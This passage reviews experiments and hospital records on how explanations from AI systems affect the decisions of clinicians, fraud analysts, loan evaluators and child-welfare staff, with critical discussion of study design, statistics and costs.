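Other experiments have misled specialists on easier tasks. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians' reactions depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

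| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Twenty of these 46 physicians had practised for at least ten years after training, yet the group abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Relying on citations was still sensible overall. It was associated with 93 changes from a wrong answer to a right one and 15 changes in the other direction. The AI was right on 92.9 percent of the questions where most raters thought the citations supported its answer, compared with 65.8 percent of the others.

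The table does not prove that citations caused the changes of mind, because no group saw the answers without citations. A physician who already found an answer convincing may also have judged its sources more generously. The second row contains only 48 decisions. Still, a plausible citation under a wrong answer is a hazard, and a physician can't remove that hazard just by checking that the citation exists.

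Written explanations have also misled health professionals reading scans. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared text, heatmaps and both together on chest X-rays, using AI advice and explanations that were sometimes wrong. The 85 participants relied too much on the AI when given only text, and less so when they also had a heatmap, possibly because they could check one against the other and notice, for example, that the text described the left lung while the heatmap highlighted the right.

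### Explanations that seemed to help

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a better result for written reasoning. They recruited 101 US radiologists, who averaged nearly 14 years in medicine, and gave them all the same 20 cases, each with a short history and CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's answers in a different format: a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

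| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 13 of 20 | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points | 30% |

(For the ranked list, the figures count only the first diagnosis. The ranges cover cases where the accompanying explanation was correct and cases where it was not.)

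Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians spot the AI's errors. In their study, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses less often with reasoning than with a ranked list, whose first entry they followed most of the time even when it was wrong. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with reasoning as with a short answer, so the results don't show that reasoning helps more than a short answer does.

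Part of the advantage of reasoning also came from GPT-4 itself, which got one more case right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave the short answer. One case can account for up to five points of a radiologist's score, and the gap between the two groups was 7.2 points. When the researchers looked only at cases where all formats were right or all were wrong, accuracy was 89.6 percent with the short answer, 94.0 with reasoning and 95.8 with the ranked list, and reasoning had no significant advantage. A regression that allowed for the correctness of each answer still favoured reasoning. A hospital choosing a product may care most about the combined effect of better answers and better presentation, but that effect isn't evidence that reading the reasoning improved accuracy.

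Explanations in specialists' own terms have slightly improved melanoma diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images each. Their network, trained to recognise the visual signs that dermatologists use, could name the sign behind a prediction and mark its location. The dermatologists' accuracy was 79.9 percent with the network's predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations as well.

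The difference of 2.8 points amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Every participant saw the images first with the prediction alone and later with the explanation, so some of the gain could come from looking twice. The researchers consider this unlikely, since radiologists in other studies were poor at recognising images they had seen before. A group that saw the prediction alone both times would have shown whether a second look helped. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether AI helped the dermatologists at all.

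Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists did not simply accept what they saw. With explanations, their eyes stopped at an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed with the network and 16.7 when they agreed. But the extra attention did not clearly help them catch mistakes. When the network was wrong, there was no significant difference between predictions alone and predictions with explanations.

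*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a randomised trial from *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans, without AI, with predictions alone, or with predictions and markings on the scan. The AI was right in 80 percent of cases. Compared with no AI, correct advice with markings multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. A reader who would be right 80 percent of the time without AI would be right 88 percent of the time with such advice. The 1.84 figure combines the effects of the advice and the markings, and it excludes cases where the AI was wrong.

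*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, an earlier account of the study, reports its main finding, that readers lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. This is partly a result of the design, since an AI that is right on 40 scans and wrong on ten gives readers four times as many chances to reject correct advice. A reader who rejected 10 percent of the correct advice would misread four scans, while one who accepted 30 percent of the wrong advice would misread three. With a less accurate AI, accepting wrong advice would matter relatively more. The finding is still useful, because warning doctors against over-reliance can make them reject good advice as well.

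### Whether the advice comes first

Software can show its advice immediately or only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues tested both orders. Half the participants judged each photograph without the advice and then with it. The rest started with the advice and then judged the photograph again with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was almost the same for both orders. It differed by half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, and neither difference was significant.

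Seeing the AI's advice first may have made people more likely to go along with its mistakes. The share of lay people who deferred was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the advice came first, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written rationales. But the researchers divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of display and order, about 19 in each, so that increase represents three or four people.

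Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which early suggestions improved physicians' accuracy and suggestions that came after a first hypothesis did little. Both can be right, because a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis is less easily swayed by the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Asking for the doctor's view first makes most sense where the AI's mistakes are common or dangerous, and least sense where, as in the brain-scan trial, doctors lose more by dismissing correct advice.

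### Ratings and performance

Many studies ask clinicians whether they like or trust an explanation but do not measure whether it improves their decisions. Clinicians can like an explanation that does not help them decide better. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 imaging studies and found that heatmaps and other attributions often improved clinicians' opinion of the software, but their effect on decisions was unclear. Similar cases and explanations based on medical concepts improved both opinions and decisions in several studies. The reviewers call this evidence methodologically fragile, and they rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias.

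In a study of brain tumour grading, showing surgeons an explanation added almost nothing to the AI's prediction. Guo, Hamarneh and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans each. The AI was 88.0 percent accurate, and the researchers chose its heatmap method from 16 candidates. The surgeons were 82.5 percent accurate alone, 87.7 percent with the prediction and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and the heatmap. The prediction brought them to about the AI's own level of accuracy, and the further gain from the heatmap was not significant. The heatmap showed which areas of the scan the prediction was based on, but it did not name a feature of the tumour that the surgeons could have used to challenge the prediction.

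Confidence can also rise without a matching gain in accuracy. The physicians in the dermatology experiment became significantly more confident only with heatmaps and written rationales, although the AI's prediction alone had improved their accuracy at least as much. But their confidence also became a better indicator of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 with rationales, compared with 0.08 without AI. That could help in a clinic, where doctors who know when to be unsure can order another test or ask a colleague.

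People can trust a model more after reading about its quality, even if they don't take in what they read. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, along with trial results and a model's predictions. After reading how the model had performed in validation, the physicians rated it as more reliable, but most could not describe the validation procedures.

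Some experiments measure how far people move towards the advice. The usual score is the weight of advice,

$$\text{weight}=\frac{\text{final decision}-\text{first decision}}{\text{advice}-\text{first decision}}$$

so a surgeon who planned to order two units of blood, saw a recommendation of four and settled on three would score 0.5. Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and Clinician Friendly Explanations*, used it with 63 doctors who were ordering blood before operations. The average weight was 0.50 for the recommendation alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart, and 0.73 with the chart and an explanation in clinical language. Doctors evidently found the clinical language more persuasive than the chart. The lay people in the dermatology experiment were also more willing to follow advice that came with a rationale, and it cost them accuracy whenever the AI was wrong, so a higher weight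 is not in itself an improvement.

So far, the evidence on checking an AI's answer one claim at a time is mainly about trust. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which software splits a treatment recommendation into separate statements and links each to the passage in a medical guideline that supports it. In a randomised trial on cancer treatment, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians and found that the method had a large effect on trust compared with traditional explanations.

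Links to specific statements should make errors easier to find than one citation for a whole answer. The physicians in the citation experiment show why higher trust does not prove this. A trial would have to include recommendations containing a wrong claim and count how many clinicians noticed it.

Clinicians do not always like explanations, either. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), Carvallo, Parra and colleagues had medical experts sort research articles by study design using a transformer that highlighted words according to their attention weights. The model sorted accurately, but the experts did not find the weights particularly helpful. Their opinion depended on the presentation, and they preferred brighter text or a coloured background to bars, although exact values are easier to read from bars. The radiologists who tested GPT-4 rated all its formats as about equally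 helpful despite large differences in performance, so a hospital that chose its software by asking staff would have missed those differences.

### Why the results conflict

These experiments used the word "explanation" for very different things. A rationale gives a complete account and leaves the reader little to do. With similar images, the reader has to make a comparison, and with the named signs in the melanoma study, the reader can check them against the skin. Small changes within one type of explanation also matter. An earlier version of the melanoma software listed every sign the network had found, including doubtful ones, and did not significantly improve on predictions alone. The later version showed only the sign with the highest confidence. The researchers think the long list confused people, although the later network was also more accurate.

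The result also depends on the gap in skill between the person and the AI. Morton, in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, reports that physicians in internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays significantly better with annotated advice. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes a 2026 study in which 12 readers of brain MRI scans typed their findings into a language model and got possible diagnoses back. The more experienced readers got more accurate answers because they described their findings better, but the answers helped them less. A result from one level of training therefore doesn't apply to another, even with the same software.

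An AI's accuracy can determine whether its help narrows or widens the gap in physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin. Xu and colleagues trained their networks to perform about equally well on both, and with the AI's help the gap shrank from 4.6 to 2.9 points. They compare this with an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which an AI that was right 84 percent of the time also narrowed the gap, but one that was right 47 percent of the time widened it.

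Averages also combine people who react in opposite ways. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations based on typical example images reduced it slightly more, but not significantly, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without them. With only ten participants, two or three unusual ones can determine whether a study reports a benefit.

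### What vignettes leave out

No patients were present in any of these experiments. A dermatologist normally asks how long a mole has been there, touches it and looks at the others nearby, but the participants could do none of this. They probably relied more on the AI as a result, because they had less evidence of their own to check its advice against.

The melanoma study also used an unusual mix of cases. Half its images were melanomas, whereas most moles in a clinic are harmless. If a doctor catches 80 percent of melanomas and clears 80 percent of harmless moles, about 80 percent of the doctor's alarms are correct in a set with eight of each. Among 1,000 moles that include ten melanomas, the same doctor raises eight correct alarms and 198 false ones, so only about 4 percent are correct. An explanation that makes every alarm more convincing would do much more harm when melanomas are this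 rare, and an experiment with an even mix would not reveal it.

Participants also had little opportunity to learn. Someone who sees 12 photographs, gets wrong advice on two and isn't told which two can't discover when the AI tends to fail. A radiologist who uses the same software for a year may learn that it does poorly on a certain kind of scan, or may stop reading its explanations. Xu and colleagues and Spitzer and colleagues both tested people in a single session, so their results describe first-time use.

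Participants in an experiment also don't have to answer for their decisions. In a hospital, a doctor who is wrong to override an AI, or wrong to follow it, may have to justify the decision to the patient's family or a court. That could change how readily doctors accept advice, and they might copy the AI's written rationale into the patient's notes as a defence. Interruptions and fatigue also make hospital work different from an experiment. In the brain-scan trial, where readers had no queue of emergencies or patient waiting, correct advice with markings saved less than two seconds per scan, a difference that could be due to chance.

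## Experiments with fraud analysts and public-sector staff

In two experiments with professional fraud analysts, listing the factors behind a model's risk score did not significantly improve decisions. Explanations helped loan evaluators in two field experiments, at least under some conditions. Such experiments are still rare outside medicine, and the few with public-sector staff have mostly recorded the staff's opinions or tested a score without an explanation.

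### Three analysts and 1,300 payments

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues asked three professional fraud analysts to accept or decline past payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model had given all the payments scores in the middle range, where it is least certain and staff normally decide. The analysts worked first from the payment data alone, then with the model's score, and finally with six factors behind the score as well. The factors came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for decision trees.

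| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

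The score saved the analysts about 15 seconds per payment, but their accuracy fell to about chance level, which was 50% because half the payments in the sample were fraudulent. This fall was significant only by the study's lenient standard (p = 0.08). Accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but that difference was not significant.

### The same analysts, a different design

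Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using payments they had not seen before. This time 15 percent of the payments were fraudulent, the real rate among payments that staff review. The analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 payments, and the main measure was lost revenue.

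The researchers also added two kinds of sham explanation. One listed randomly chosen model inputs, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. If analysts do as well with a sham as with SHAP, they aren't benefiting from SHAP's information about the model.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Revenue lost to errors | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
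| Data alone | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Score and random factors | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant factors | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

The score now raised accuracy, but adding explanations did not raise it significantly further. Differences in lost revenue were not significant either. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by 14 to 16 seconds per payment compared with the score alone, or about four hours over 1,000 payments.

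The analysts recognised the sham explanations and rated the information on those screens as poor, but they decided about as well with sham explanations as with real ones. They were sure of 36 percent of their decisions with LIME and 24 percent with the score alone, although LIME had the highest losses in the table. In the 2021 experiment, the same analysts had been the least likely to say that LIME helped them decide faster.

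The analysts caught a smaller share of the fraud with every list of factors, real or sham, than with the score alone. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, and the difference was not significant for the real explanations. A larger experiment should still check this result, because missed fraud is the more expensive error.

Practice may also have made the analysts faster in the later stages, because all three went through the stages in the same order. The researchers added ten minutes to the timings for every escalated payment. Escalations fell from 5.9 to 2.2 percent when the score appeared, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment.

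### Which changes altered the conclusion

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so the two experiments can't fully separate their effects. The effect of the fraud rate on accuracy is easy to calculate, however. With 15 percent fraud,

$$\text{accuracy}=0.15\times\text{fraud caught}+0.85\times\text{legitimate payments accepted}$$

Applying this to the 2021 results gives 77 percent for data alone, 72 percent for the score and 78 to 80 percent for the three explanations. The explanations are now slightly ahead of data alone instead of behind it, although the analysts' decisions are the same. The analysts blocked fewer legitimate payments when they had explanations, and this counts for more when most payments are legitimate.

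Even after adjusting for the fraud rate, the score lowered accuracy by 5 points in the 2021 experiment, whereas it raised accuracy by nearly 6 in the 2022 one. The analysts must have used the score differently. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that people who expect mostly legitimate payments may judge badly when half are fraudulent. The option to escalate may also have helped, and chance could have contributed, since the 2021 score condition had only 200 payments.

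This reversal also removed the apparent benefit of explanations. In 2021 they seemed to repair damage done by the score, and in 2022 there was no damage to repair. (The 2022 paper describes the earlier improvement as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not.)

The new measure mattered more for judging the score than for judging the explanations. The score raised accuracy by 5.6 points but reduced lost revenue by only 0.6 points, because it mainly stopped analysts from blocking legitimate payments and barely changed how much fraud they caught. Measuring only accuracy would have led to the same conclusion about explanations.

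### Choosing a measure by cost

After consulting the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the payment. This covers the lost goods, card-company charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. They set the cost of blocking a legitimate payment at 0.8 times its value, made up of a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing a customer whose future purchases are worth three times as much:

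$$0.5+0.1\times 3=0.8$$

Suppose that analysts review 1,000 payments of $100 each, of which 150 are fraudulent, and that a new tool makes them more suspicious:

| | Frauds missed | Legitimate payments blocked | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 150 | 0 | 85.0% | $45,000 |
| Analysts without the tool | 75 | 85 | 84.0% | $29,300 |
| Analysts with the tool | 45 | 153 | 80.2% | $25,740 |

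The tool catches 30 more frauds, worth $9,000, but also blocks 68 more legitimate payments, which cost $5,440. It therefore saves $3,560, even though it lowers accuracy by 3.8 points. Accepting every payment is the most accurate policy but by far the most expensive.

The saving depends on the estimated costs. If a missed fraud cost only the value of the payment, the tool would lose the retailer $2,440. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis assuming a missed fraud cost between one and six times the payment, and varied the other estimates. They found no significant difference in lost revenue between the conditions under any combination of these estimates.

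The measure also covers only the retailer's interests, so a customer's failed card payment counts only if it loses the retailer money. A benefits agency that copied this approach could record a wrongly refused claim as a saving, so it would have to add the claimant's loss to the measure. Hospitals have a similar difficulty weighing a missed melanoma against an unnecessary appointment.

### Loan evaluators

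Lenders may wait months to learn that a loan was a mistake, and they don't find out which rejected applicants would have repaid. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides? How Algorithms and Humans Interact in Judges' Decisions About Bail* points out that seeing only lenient mistakes can push people towards harsh decisions.

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, report a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. They varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm did better together than either did alone, and the size of the improvement varied across the four conditions.

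In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that seeing the algorithm's rationale helped evaluators judge when to disagree with it, because they could notice when the factors it highlighted seemed to contradict each other. They did not disagree much more often, but they rejected fewer applicants who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who defaulted. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the results worse.

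*1 + 1 > 2?* reports a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, in which evaluators helped only when they had both explanations and extensive information. They then achieved a lower default rate than the machine alone, and the gap between men and women shrank. The researchers found that these evaluators corrected some of the machine's mistakes by connecting new details to others that had been overlooked.

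The fraud analysts also had plenty of information, including addresses, device details and card histories, so information and an explanation are not always enough. One possible reason is that they saw only payments the model was unsure about. In interviews after the 2022 experiment, one analyst reported saving time by ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another checked them carefully. The analysts asked for explanations they could verify against the rest of the file, and for a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been.

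Financial incentives can also discourage people from looking at explanations. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants act as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. When an explanation showed that the AI had penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations appeared to be purely financial. If a bank makes explanations optional, its staff may therefore not open them when they would reveal discrimination.

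These experiments did not test paragraphs written by a language model, and published tests of such paragraphs with loan officers, benefit assessors or judges are hard to find. Su (2025) registered a randomised trial, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, in which some commercial loan officers can ask an assistant built on general-purpose AI models for advice, but the registration gives no results.

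### Risk scores for bail and loans

An older experiment covered both bail and lending, with lay people in place of judges and loan officers. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited 1,156 people online for the bail task and 732 for the loan task. Each person estimated the risk for 40 real cases with known outcomes, and earned more for better estimates:

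$$\text{score}=1-(\text{estimate}-\text{outcome})^2$$

The outcome is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, so an estimate of 30 percent scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults.

On the loan task, people averaged 0.757 without advice and 0.802 with the model's prediction, while the model alone scored 0.823. Adding the factors that had raised or lowered the prediction did not improve people's estimates on either task. On loans, this was the only display with which people relied more on the model when it was more accurate, but on bail, people who saw explanations relied more on the model when it was less accurate.

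People did best when they made their own estimate before seeing the model's, although the improvement was small (0.813 on loans). This order also reduced a racial disparity in the bail task. When the model's estimate was higher than people's own, those who saw only its prediction gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. Asking people for their own estimate first cut this gap from 0.38 to 0.07. In the dermatology experiments, the order made almost no difference to accuracy.

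More recent work involves real judges but tests a score without an added explanation. *Triage Score* (2026) uses an experiment in Utah to compare the decisions of judges alone, judges with a pretrial risk score, and the score alone. In such data, "release" means only that the judge required no cash bail, and the defendant may have stayed in jail because of other charges.

### Explanation screens for child-welfare staff

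For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked with 19 social workers and supervisors who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate in a Colorado county. Teams spend five to ten minutes on each report. In a trial session, teams saw a risk score from 1 to 20. They often ignored the score when it contradicted their own view, and one team said it did not know what the score meant.

The researchers designed five screens to help staff. One used SHAP to list the factors that raised or lowered a child's score, and another let staff change a factor and see how the score changed. The others showed similar past cases, the model's most important factors overall, and the typical factors at each score. Staff worried that seeing similar cases would encourage biased decisions, so the researchers left that screen out of the formal test. Staff also feared that colleagues would mistake the factors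 they could change on screen for causes of harm.

Thirteen screeners then tried the remaining screens. They rated the SHAP list as helpful in 91.8 percent of their case reviews, compared with 20.5 percent for the typical factors and 16.4 percent for the changeable ones. They never chose the overall list of important factors.

These ratings are not evidence of better decisions. The researchers used real case descriptions but generated the model's data artificially to protect families, so they had no outcomes to check the decisions against. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting the model was that its score matched their own judgment, and that kind of trust won't help them notice their own mistakes.

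The test did reveal practical faults in the explanations. The model was a regression, which researchers often call interpretable, but it had 461 factors. Some overlapped, such as a child's age in years and a separate yes-or-no entry for each age group, so the list could show one as important and the other as irrelevant. One screener could not see why missing birth dates for two parents should lower the risk. Zytek and colleagues merged the overlapping factors by adding their SHAP values, replaced "true" and "false" with plain statements, and cut the default list to ten factors.

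## Records from hospitals

Deaths from sepsis fell after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced an alert that lists its reasons, but the records can't show whether listing the reasons helped. Hospitals seldom run the same software with and without explanations, so their records mostly cover its predictions. They show how much a model's accuracy can vary between hospitals and over time. The explanations doctors see give little warning when accuracy drops, but engineers can use attributions differently to trace the cause.

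### A sepsis alert in San Diego

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego, estimates the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened after two of the university's emergency departments started using it in December 2022. Most medical models never go beyond tests on old data, according to *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the study.

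Every hour, the software reads a patient's laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, existing illnesses and medications. It writes a risk score into the patient's record, along with the features that contributed most to it. If the score is high enough, a nurse who opens the chart sees a warning that the patient is at risk of severe sepsis, with a list of the main factors behind the score. The nurse then chooses one of three replies: no infection suspected, treatment already in progress, or will notify the physician immediately.

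The researchers set the alert to catch 80 percent of cases. In earlier tests at that setting, about one alert in five was correct. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average. Nurses chose to notify the physician for more than half of the alerts and closed only 5.9 percent without replying.

The study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after it. Because sepsis deaths vary with the season and with how ill the patients are, the researchers used the earlier months to forecast what would have happened without the alert:

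| Outcome | Before the alert | Forecast without the alert | Observed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Received enough fluid on time | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

Every difference between the last two columns is statistically significant except the one for intensive care. The 1.9-percentage-point reduction in deaths corresponds to 22 more survivors in five months.

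More than half of that reduction depends on a forecast that deaths would rise to 11.4 percent. Compared with the earlier average, deaths fell by only 0.8 percentage points, or about nine patients. The forecast is plausible, since the alert went live in December and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. But its margin of error ran from 9.8 to 13.0 percent, so the observed 9.5 percent was only just outside it. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites, a "safety net" hospital.

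The definition of sepsis could have affected the result too. Patients counted as septic only if doctors had taken a blood culture and given at least four days of antibiotics. If the alert led doctors to treat milder infections, it could have added low-risk patients to the count and lowered the death rate without saving anyone. The number of septic patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day. However, winter may explain the rise, and patients were about as ill at the onset of sepsis after the launch as before it, which makes this bias less likely. Boussina and colleagues did not examine patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

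### What the reasons contributed

Every nurse who saw the warning also saw the reasons, so the study can't separate their effects. The departments had also surveyed nurses, held teaching sessions and given staff frequent feedback, and the alert included a chat function for contacting the physician. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general. They accept that they can't draw definitive conclusions about cause, because no department worked without the alert during the same months.

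The nurses' replies give some evidence of how the alert might have worked. For an 80-year-old man with typical illnesses, the researchers estimate that antibiotics would start 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose to notify the physician, and 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse suspected no infection. However, nurses probably notified physicians about the patients who looked sickest, and physicians would have treated those patients sooner anyway. The replies also don't show whether a nurse had read the reasons.

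To measure the effect of the reasons, a hospital could randomly assign some nurses to see the alert with reasons and others to see the alert alone. Deaths would be an impractical measure. Suppose the reasons alone lowered the death rate from 9.5 to 9.0 percent. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 53,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. These two departments see about 2,900 a year, so the trial would take 36 years. Researchers could get an answer much sooner by measuring how often nurses call a physician or how quickly patients get antibiotics.

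How software delivers its advice can make a large difference by itself. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, covers 15 studies of predictive and decision-support systems and finds a clear difference in results between software built into clinical routines and software that only issues passive alerts. In one US study of 20,506 patients, prompts based on a model's predictions raised the share of patients with a documented conversation about serious illness from 3.4 to 13.5 percent. If a hospital adds an explanation and redesigns its routine at the same time, it could easily credit the wrong change for any improvement.

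The San Diego system has also changed since the study. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a version in which a language model evaluates 19 possible conditions when COMPOSER's score falls in an uncertain range. The 2024 results may not apply to that version.

### Insulin doses in Shanghai

Since December 2022, Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used a neural network to recommend insulin doses for inpatients with type 2 diabetes. Doctors see the recommended dose and can click "Expand explanation" for the ten factors that mattered most. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate study that tested the explanations with eight clinicians and the records of 40 patients.

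The clinicians chose doses without help, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation, with at least a week between rounds. The researchers measured how far each choice was from a dose set by three specialists:

| Help | Average error | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

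The explanation reduced the error by a further 0.12 units, which was not a significant improvement on the dose alone. Only the combination of dose and explanation was significantly better than no help. Everyone saw the same cases and went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may account for some of the gain. The four junior clinicians became significantly more accurate, while the accuracy of the four senior ones barely changed. Both groups became more confident.

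The explanations use an extension of Shapley values that also gives credit to pairs of features, such as a change in insulin followed by a change in blood sugar. Specialists reviewed early versions, and engineers turned their objections into rules that the explanations had to follow. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin dropped from 6 to 3 units, and blood sugar after lunch then rose. The original explanation listed this pair as a reason to lower the next dose, which makes no medical sense. With the new rules, the software listed it as a reason to raise the dose.

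He and colleagues added these rules to the calculation of the explanation but did not change the network that recommends the dose. If the network really had lowered the dose for a senseless reason, the new explanation hid a fault that the first one had shown. The first explanation may also have been inaccurate, since the software estimates these values from samples. Engineers could check by changing the two entries and running the network again. Specialists rated 74.3 percent of the final version's items fully correct, up from 52.5 percent, but they were judging whether the items agreed with medical knowledge, which is a test of plausibility. The same kind of correction would have hidden the asthma rule in the pneumonia model.

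The researchers also gave the clinicians faulty explanations for ten cases, made by shuffling which factor went with which effect. With these, the benefit shrank or reversed, particularly for junior doctors. This suggests that the clinicians took in the content of the explanations, whereas the fraud analysts in the previous section decided about as well with sham explanations as with real ones. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so some of the loss may be a justified drop in confidence.

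He and colleagues chose not to use attention weights to explain predictions, partly because the weights can vary with fluctuations in training. COMPOSER also displays a list of features. Imaging software is harder to judge by eye, because an attention heatmap can look much like a Grad-CAM heatmap. A hospital that buys such software should ask the vendor which method it uses, since the two have performed very differently in faithfulness tests.

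### Software that doctors stop opening

Doctors in a busy emergency department may not look at an AI system's advice. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two emergency units, only one of which had the software. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients.

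Use of the software nevertheless fell from 68 to 30 percent over the four weeks. Within each shift, the odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28 percent for every hour worked. At that rate, a doctor with a 60 percent chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29 percent chance four hours later. Yesil blames fatigue, which may well explain the drop within shifts. The decline over the month could also have happened because the novelty had worn off, or because doctors had learned which cases the software helped with. Doctors were much more likely to use it when they needed a radiology consultation.

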